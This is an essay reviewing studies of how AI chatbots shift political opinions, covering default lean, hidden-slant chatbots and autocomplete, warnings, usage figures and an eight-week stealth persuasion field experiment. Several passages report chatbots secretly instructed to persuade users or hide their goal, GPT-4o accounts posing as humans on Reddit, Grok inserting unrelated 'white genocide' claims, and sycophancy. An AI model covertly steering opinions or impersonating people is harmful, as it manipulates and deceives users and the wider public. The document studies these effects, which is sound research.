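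The default effect is also the least certain of the three. It wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. This weakens the overall result but doesn't refute it, because a small effect is harder to detect in part of a sample. The comparison with Wikipedia also measures the difference between two sources, not how far either is from a neutral account. That difference still matters if people now ask a chatbot what they would once have looked up.

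GPT-4o also tended to give a liberal framing to similar events that the participants didn't read about, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. It did so even when it wasn't told to write as a historian. Other models may have a weaker or different lean.

The liberal version moved all three groups by nearly the same amount, which would leave the spread of opinion almost unchanged. Under the simple model, conservatives would have moved furthest and the spread would have narrowed. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives, which would widen the gap between them and liberals. The estimates are too imprecise to establish either pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that a shared slant always makes opinions more alike.

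A summary can also inform people while it influences them. In Karell, Shu and colleagues' *Generating the Past* (2025), readers of AI-written history scored higher on knowledge tests than readers of Wikipedia. According to *AI's hidden bias*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the Yale study, the effects on opinion are modest but "could compound" with frequent use. This is possible but untested in the study, where participants read only two summaries and gave their opinions straight afterwards.

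### Talking with a model nobody has steered

Studies of conversations provide weaker evidence that chatbots shift opinion when they haven't been told to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with an LLM whose positions the researchers had already measured. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. But the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations moved people over 10 points more than the rest did. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no effect, and they could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

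*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by contrast, reports that models influenced voters' preferences between Joe Biden and Donald Trump even though nobody had designed them to persuade. Biden supporters and neutral voters moved further towards Biden when the model's answers favored him more strongly. That link is only a correlation, since a user who praises Biden may lead the model to praise him more.

The studies may not contradict each other, since they differ in their models and subjects. A conversation about policy also lets users state their own views, and a sycophantic model may then drop some of its default lean. Someone who reads a summary of a 1919 strike gives the model no such cue and probably has less reason to be wary. The evidence for default lean so far consists of a small effect from summaries and conflicting results from conversations.

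### Chatbots with a hidden slant

The effects are clearer when researchers set the chatbot's political lean themselves. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, got feedback from the chatbot and discussed it, then submitted a final version.

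| Change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both columns, participants moved about 8.4% of the budget to the other party's priorities. For both parties, the change in education spending differs clearly from the change with the neutral chatbot, though some other rows do not. Aldahoul and colleagues, by contrast, found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. One reason for the difference may be that nearly half of Fisher's participants wanted advice and asked the chatbot what it thought of their budget, and a budget is easy to adjust by a few points without giving up a principle.

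In the other task, participants looked up obscure topics with questions much like search queries. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. Even so, on two topics that liberals usually support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act, the chatbot with a hidden conservative slant roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift for members of both parties, compared with the neutral chatbot.

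The liberal chatbot had no more effect on those topics than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already shifted participants from both parties in a liberal direction. This could be another sign that chatbots lean liberal by default. But the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people may come to like a wildlife law just by learning what it does.

Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to classify how the chatbots argued about the budget. All three used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but they differed in framing. The conservative version emphasized security and citizens' safety, while the liberal one emphasized fairness and support for vulnerable residents. Someone auditing the chatbots only for manipulative techniques could therefore have missed the slant.

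### Suggestions that finish the sentence

A writing assistant can influence people in a way that a summary can't, because users may end up making its argument themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favor social media for half of this group and oppose social media for the other half.

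Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts, though they took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from its suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favorable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, each in the direction of its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and point out that other people then read what the users write. A slanted suggestion or a slanted AI edit of a social media post can therefore reach people who have never used the assistant.

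Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored it, some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and some had no help. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers gave the suggestions a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic.

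Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, one participant began with "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

The second experiment makes this result more convincing because the researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier. Those who used the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group didn't. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* adds that the effect was consistent across political leanings.

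The assistant changed attitudes more than the list of the same arguments did, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci offers three others. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily. The first two don't easily explain why attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions, although the suggestions may still have influenced what they wrote. The third explains this shift better because it requires only that people read the suggestions.

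The researchers made all these assistants lean strongly to one side. In the 2023 study, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant would probably lean less, and might continue in whichever direction the user had started. GPT-3 did this in early trials, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden instruction just before the user's latest sentence.

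### Moral advice that carries over into politics

A chatbot could also change political opinions without discussing politics. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One judged actions by moral rules (deontology) and the other by whether they produce the most overall well-being (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

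In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, it wouldn't, so both kinds of morality would reject it. This makes it possible to estimate the two inclinations separately:

**outcome-based inclination U = c − i**

**rule-based inclination D = i / (1 − U)**

Here *i* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the act would do more good, and *c* is the share they reject when it wouldn't. Someone who rejects 5 of 10 acts of the first kind and 9 of 10 of the second has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83.

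Each chatbot strengthened participants' inclination toward the type of moral reasoning it was built on. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in rule-based inclination and 0.98 SD in outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 SD. These effects are large and durable, but participants had discussed 20 dilemmas with the chatbot, far more than in a typical persuasion experiment. They also judged the same dilemmas again at the end, and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

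In the second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone, then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned. The rule-based chatbot strengthened rule-based inclinations, which lowered agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The policies included abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and compulsory military service, so an audit of left-right lean wouldn't have predicted the effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules prefer the status quo because supporting a new policy makes them feel responsible for any harm it does.

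The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect on policy views, perhaps because people who agree that outcomes matter can still disagree about what the outcomes will be. The result for the rule-based chatbot also calls for some caution, because it covers only the effect that came through changes in rule-based inclination. That chatbot also weakened outcome-based inclination, which could have affected policy views in other ways.

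### Does it help to know about the slant?

Most people in these experiments didn't notice the slant or didn't mind it. About three-quarters of those given the 2026 writing assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, people were less likely to notice a slant when the assistant shared their view. Only 10% of those it agreed with noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with.

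In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that neither approach "made any dent" in the shift. Fisher and colleagues likewise found that the 54% of people who recognized their chatbot's slant moved about as far as those who didn't. This evidence is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups and the sample was small.

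Warnings have worked much better against chatbots that argue openly. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a version of ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party's sources. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28%. It also led people to write more and argue back more, so they weren't simply ignoring the chatbot.

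A short lesson that mentions no party can reduce persuasion at least as well as a message about party bias. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a paragraph explaining that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may emphasize one side of an issue. A chatbot then tried to change participants' views on housing or on one of 15 other political questions. The paragraph cut attitude change by 48%. In a separate estimate, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. The paragraph didn't significantly lower general trust in AI, whereas the message about party bias had lowered it slightly.

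The content of a warning matters more than its prominence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a campaign's chatbot about a policy. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it didn't reduce the shift, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

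Science News reports that a disclaimer like ChatGPT's "can make mistakes" notice didn't help people using the writing assistant either. The notice is about errors, which a slanted suggestion may not contain, but warnings about bias also failed, so vague wording can't fully explain the result. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions. Timing probably doesn't fully explain it, because Orchinik and Rand's paragraph worked even though people read it before the conversation.

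A more likely explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot, and those who knew about its bias or its instructions did so more. Autocomplete allows no such exchange. The suggestion appears as the rest of the user's own sentence, while the user is busy deciding what to say. This remains a guess, because no experiment has compared the same warning in both settings.

None of these experiments tested a warning on people reading an ordinary default summary. The warnings that halved persuasion told people that someone was, or might be, using the chatbot to persuade them. A default lean may be unintended, in which case the only honest warning would be that the answer might be slanted. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a similar message, which said that AI models have biases in no particular direction and that their developers try to correct them. It protected people significantly less than the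 messages about party bias.

In the simple model, a warning that halves the weight people give to a uniform answer, from 0.2 to 0.1, would leave the standard deviation of opinion at 1.8 instead of 1.6. It would also preserve mistaken views. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, 34.4% of people gave up their economic misconception altogether after talking with ChatGPT, compared with 22.1% in the group that had read the strongest message about its bias.

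## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose what people read or discussed. In ordinary use, a slanted chatbot can change someone's view of Proposition 40 only if that person asks about the tax or something close enough for the chatbot to bring it up. Its influence therefore depends on both how often people talk to chatbots about politics and how persuasive the answers are.

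### How often politics comes up

Anthropic classified 250,000 American conversations with Claude from September 21 to 27 for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and covered Election Day in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) is based on aggregate data that Anthropic released on conversations from April and May.

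| When | Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–May | Mainly about politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
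| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

Two of the figures are about 0.5%, but they measure different things. Free Systems would count a question about Mayor Mamdani's grocery store experiment in New York as politics, but Anthropic would not count it as a conversation about elections. A student's essay on immigration policy would count towards the 5.75%, although it might appear under homework in the April and May data. The 5.75% figure is more than ten times the other two because it includes every conversation that touches on a political subject, whatever its main purpose.

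Free Systems found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half ended in an explanation. Political conversations were 0.5% of all conversations, so those ending in advice or a recommendation were 0.015% of the total, similar to the 0.01% in which people asked Claude how to vote.

Elections raise these shares. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary increased the share of political conversations by about 20%. The increase before the general election was far larger, with the share about elections or voting roughly ten times higher on Election Day than in late September. *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity rose to only slightly more than 1% of activity across Anthropic's products in the weeks before the 2024 vote. The two elections aren't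 strictly comparable, because a single day's peak will always be higher than an average over weeks.

Claude is also only one chatbot, and its users may be unusual. Their most common requests include business operations, homework and promotional writing. But the low share doesn't appear to be peculiar to Claude. In August and September 2026, about 0.7% of 202,521 conversations on a chatbot built for a field experiment concerned the midterms.

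### From conversations to people

A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 80 in eight weeks. If 0.51% of conversations are about elections, and every user is equally likely to start one, about a third of users with that level of use will have at least one election conversation in that time. A few politically interested people probably account for many of these conversations, so the actual share of users would be lower.

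*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for that purpose, mostly to learn about candidates or issues. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18 (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). In February, 51% of adults didn't use chatbots at all and 24% used them daily (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). So about one chatbot user in six was asking about the election a few weeks before it. In the same February survey, 13% of adults used chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026).

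Eight percent of roughly 270 million adults is more than 20 million people. If Americans have 100 million conversations with chatbots a day, a round number chosen for illustration, the September shares would mean 510,000 conversations about elections or voting and 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation. On Election Day, more than 5 million conversations would have been about those topics.

People also read AI answers they never asked for. A voter who types "Prop 40" into a search engine may get an AI summary above the links. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,892 people for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). In the survey, 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, but a much larger group was likely to come across it through Google's search results and AI summaries. Figures on conversations with Claude don't include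 this exposure, which could matter more than the conversations do. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, an unrequested, one-sided summary of 100 words shifted participants' attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

On social media, people can read a chatbot's reply to somebody else. Grok answers users in public on X, and in May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. Readers may also not know that a comment comes from an AI. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users, but they sometimes posed as people such as a trauma counselor. The forum is also for people who want their opinions challenged,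 so the study is weak evidence of how people react to arguments they didn't invite.

### An eight-week field experiment

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested stealth persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and image features like those of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences so that the new one would feel familiar.

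For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Trust in it rose slightly. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- **Stealth (1,422 people).** The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the subject came up naturally.
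- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **Single conversation (632 people).** These people used the same chatbot as the control group for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The researchers chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few politicians talk about it, so many people probably don't have firm views on it, and a chatbot can connect it to everyday questions about jobs, money or automation. AI companies might also want to promote it. A nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

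| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect runs from about 0 to 0.07 SD, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the hypothetical vote is even less certain, ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

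In the simple model of opinion, a supporter at 4 on the five-point scale who hears a case for moving to 1 and shifts by 0.49 points has given that case a weight of about 0.16, close to the 0.2 used in the earlier examples. A shift of 0.05 points implies a weight of less than 0.02. At a weight of 0.02, even giving everyone an identical answer would reduce an SD of 2 only to 1.96.

### Why stealth persuasion did so little

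The chatbot seldom had a chance to make its argument, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then gave everyone in the study an economics story in their daily news digest and suggestions for conversations about money and the economy. By the end, the share had risen to 60%.

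There would have been fewer opportunities for persuasion on more contentious subjects. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, compared with 1.8% about economic problems and 4.5% about everyday money and work.

But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole stealth group, including the people whose chatbot never argued its side. Simply comparing the people it reached with everyone else would be misleading, because people who ask about jobs and taxes may hold different views anyway. Instead, the researchers divided the effect on the whole group by the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned argument. The secret instructions raised that share by 51 percentage points:

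**effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD**

The published estimate is 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. The calculation assumes that the instructions changed people's views only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side.

The arguments were also brief. Sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation and 212 in a typical overt one. Stealth users had usually come for help with something else, while the overt chatbot argued about basic income throughout.

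A separate test on the same platform suggests that persuasion depends partly on what people are paying attention to. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favorably or to be balanced. The favorable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a lasting effect on attitudes when the conversation is about the issue itself.

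The effect was no larger among people predicted to give the chatbot more openings to make its argument. To predict this, the researchers replayed each person's conversations from before the eight weeks and counted how often the chatbot would have found an opening. This let them compare people with similar habits in the stealth and control groups. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations per person, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

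This is weaker evidence against a cumulative effect than it sounds. If every persuasive conversation had shifted people equally, the first of those groups would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the second, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The effect may also have faded between conversations. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD when the researchers extended the window to a week. These comparisons are only suggestive, because people's own behavior determined which group they were in.

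The weekly surveys also showed no sign of a gradual shift in opinion. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment but canceled it because the effect was so small.

### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased (by about 0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). But during the eight weeks, they sent about as many messages and trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did.

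Velez and colleagues conclude that secret persuasion has a commercial cost. A company could get a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but more users would notice. The overt chatbot was far more conspicuous, and participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chat about autumn. A reward model used to predict which replies users would like better also scored stealth replies higher than overt replies to the same messages.

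This check on companies works best when a chatbot departs from what users expect. If it has framed taxes the same way since they started using it, they have no earlier framing to compare. Many people in the writing-assistant experiments didn't notice even a strong slant.

### How far the result extends

Some aspects of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, and the researchers added features that steered them towards economic subjects. The sample was also unusual. About half of the participants were registered Democrats and only 16% were Republicans, and 83% had voted in 2024.

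Other features could have made persuasion harder. The instructions limited the chatbot to a sentence or two, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive, although such training had helped considerably in the laboratory. Participants also learned when they enrolled that they might encounter persuasive information, but this warning can't explain the tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion because everyone received it.

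The most important limitation for public opinion is that the control group also used a chatbot, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a secret argument to a chatbot rather than the effect of using one. The stealth and control groups had the same underlying models, with the same default answers. If those defaults moved everyone's views on the economy a little to the left, comparing the groups would not reveal that shift.

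A chatbot's default lean can also shape its answers to questions users already ask, without a chance to bring up a separate issue. Someone who asks what causes unemployment gets an answer that puts some causes first and leaves others out. Because the whole answer addresses the user's question, it may hold their attention better than an aside about basic income. A default could also affect hundreds of issues at once and last for years. The experiment gives little reason to expect large effects from that, but it tested one issue for eight weeks and can't rule them out.

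The chatbot always argued against the user's view, so supporters and opponents of basic income heard opposite arguments, and any effect would tend to bring their views closer together. A company that wanted to promote basic income would instead argue for it with everyone, including people who already agreed.

### Will the effects stay small?

The field experiment fits a broader argument made several months earlier in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Velez is a co-author of both papers. The earlier paper predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them. Chatbots make political information easier to get, but many people never wanted much of it, and the paper predicts that most will go on consuming little political news. It also predicts that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale.

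Getting people's attention is also expensive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that a gradual loss of trust in institutions is a greater danger than AI swinging an election.

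Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to AI's success in laboratory settings. That seems reasonable for large effects, which people would probably have noticed, but less convincing for small ones. If chatbots had moved support for Proposition 40 by half a percentage point, nobody could have detected it from the result.

A shift of half a point occasionally decides an election. If a chatbot reaches a fifth of voters and moves one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other, 0.2% of the electorate switches and the margin changes by 0.4 points. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close race, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their daily lives.

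The skeptics' case also depends on who asks. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and engaged people are usually the hardest to persuade. This seems right for a presidential race, but perhaps not for the rest of the ballot. Anthropic found that during the midterms, users were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote when a contest had a lower profile, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure. Someone can follow politics closely and still know nothing about the candidates for judge. By default, most chatbots avoid telling people how to vote, but McQue reports that some did recommend candidates.

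Robert Siebelink, a Democrat from Corona, California, turned to Claude because researching 61 candidates for governor seemed overwhelming, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Others who had used AI this way said they voted with more confidence. Velez told the newspaper that chatbots have become more accurate but probably benefit candidates who say more in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed and started looking for ways to get more favorable answers, such as publishing more material in bullet points, which chatbots seem more likely to use. A chatbot could then give thousands of voters the same slanted account of a race without its developer intending it.

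The developer's intentions matter more where a government controls the technology. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is generally skeptical in its forecast, but it makes an exception for states that build their preferred narratives into AI systems. Such a government can shape the answers people get whenever they ask, so it doesn't need to find openings for a secret argument.

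## Do conversations with chatbots narrow the spread of opinion?

Most experiments on chatbots and persuasion measured how much people's opinions changed, not whether those opinions became more alike. In early 2026, several writers predicted that chatbots would bring people's opinions closer together by reversing some of the fragmentation these writers blamed on social media.

### The case for convergence

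In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into "diverging" and "converging" ones. The printing press was diverging because it let readers compare contradictory texts and helped Protestants spread their ideas. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Viewers shared a narrow picture of the world. In 1961, CBS fired Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation.

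Matthews groups chatbots with network television because, until users give them some context, they "behave basically the same way for everyone." After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether Good had tried to run the agent over. Grok said no, which displeased many conservatives, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Matthews doubts the comparison with television mainly because chatbots can be sycophantic.

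According to Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams built on this argument and called LLMs a "technocratising" force. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to Williams's essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, from March 3, 2026. In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that LLMs move some of it back, partly because AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence. Highly partisan or false answers would make the product worse and expose the companies to lawsuits.

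William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization, expect commercial incentives to have the opposite effect. They point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that a free product funded by advertising makes money by capturing attention. Which prediction is right may therefore depend on whether subscribers or advertisers pay for most chatbots.

Matthews and Williams also make different claims. Convergence means that opinions become less spread out, while "technocratising" means that they move toward the views of experts. Average opinion can move toward experts even as the public becomes more divided. Suppose experts stand at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Half the public trusts them and averages 6, and the other half distrusts them and averages 4. A chatbot passes on the expert view, and only the trusting half responds, moving a fifth of the way toward it, to 6.6.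 The public's average rises from 5 to 5.3, but the gap between the halves grows from 2 points to 2.6.

Both writers compare chatbots with social media, so their case depends partly on what chatbots replace. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* calls AI a "centralizing" technology and cites a study of Google searches in early 2026. When Google showed an AI summary, the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72%. In the audit by Robertson and colleagues, partisans diverged mainly in which links they opened, so fewer clicks could mean less divergence even if the summaries changed nobody's mind.

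The Argument also raises an objection to its own thesis: people can use the same few AIs for opposite purposes, since a chatbot will make the strongest case for almost any position on request.

### A test with simulated users

John Burn-Murdoch tried to test the thesis for the Financial Times in March 2026, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had LLMs play the part of users discussing politics and society with Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

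All four chatbots moved simulated users away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved most users toward the center-right but conservative hardliners back toward the center. The other three moved most users toward the center-left and far-left users back toward the center. This remained true when the chatbots knew the user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

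The main objection is that Burn-Murdoch never measured a human opinion after a conversation. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, explains in UnHerd (2026) that the analysis calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's initial position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). Burn-Murdoch justified this with the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the chatbots in those experiments were instructed to persuade. Rosen-Birch also doubts that an LLM playing a user is a good model of how a person changes their mind.

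The averaging rule is the simple model of opinion with *w* set to 0.2, so it always moves simulated users toward the chatbot's answer. A user at 0 who gets any answer above 0 becomes less extreme. A real person might ignore the answer, argue with it, or become more certain.

Rosen-Birch exaggerates, however, in saying that Burn-Murdoch completely ignored sycophancy. The analysis checked whether chatbots with information about users' politics still gave hardliners more moderate answers, and they did. Timoneda similarly found that GPT-5.5's answers on abortion varied with the user but stayed well inside the range of users' own views. The Financial Times analysis is therefore useful evidence of what chatbots say to people with different politics, but it does not show how those people respond.

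It also suggests that competition between chatbots would weaken convergence without reversing it. Suppose left-leaning users average 3 and use a chatbot whose answers support 4, while right-leaning users average 7 and use one whose answers support 6. At a weight of 0.2, the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. If both groups had used a chatbot that supported 5, it would have shrunk to 3.2.

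### A test with people

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how the opinions of 4,088 Americans changed and compared the results with those of deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

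The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. More than half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave. Others concerned taxes, benefits, voting or energy, including an annual wealth tax on the richest taxpayers that is related to Proposition 40. The researchers left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

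The experiment went as follows:

1. **First survey.** Participants rated the proposals on one of 12 topics from 0 to 10.
2. **Random assignment.** Each participant got one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with it. The control group, the remaining quarter, talked with it about travel.
3. **Conversation.** The discussion group could send a ready-made opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. The only hidden instruction was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average.
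4. **Second survey.** Participants rated the same proposals again.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots. Some of this movement is probably inconsistency, since people rarely give identical answers twice, but opinions moved significantly more than in the control group.

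Talking with a chatbot tended to move average support for a proposal in the same direction as deliberation had in the deliberative polls. For the political proposals, this association had a *p*-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time. The control group showed no such association, so thinking about the proposals or merely using a chatbot can't easily explain it. The pattern also held within each party and among people with different initial views.

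The effects on the spread of opinion were different:

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SD of opinion, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| SD of opinion, proposals about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The increase in the SD after the conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (*p* = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that chatbots widen the spread of opinion, but it is stronger evidence against a substantial narrowing. If the SD rose less in the control group, as the researchers' interpretation implies, a *p*-value of 0.07 is consistent with only a very small narrowing effect. By comparison, even a weight of 0.05 on a uniform answer would lower an SD of 2 by 0.1 in the simple model.

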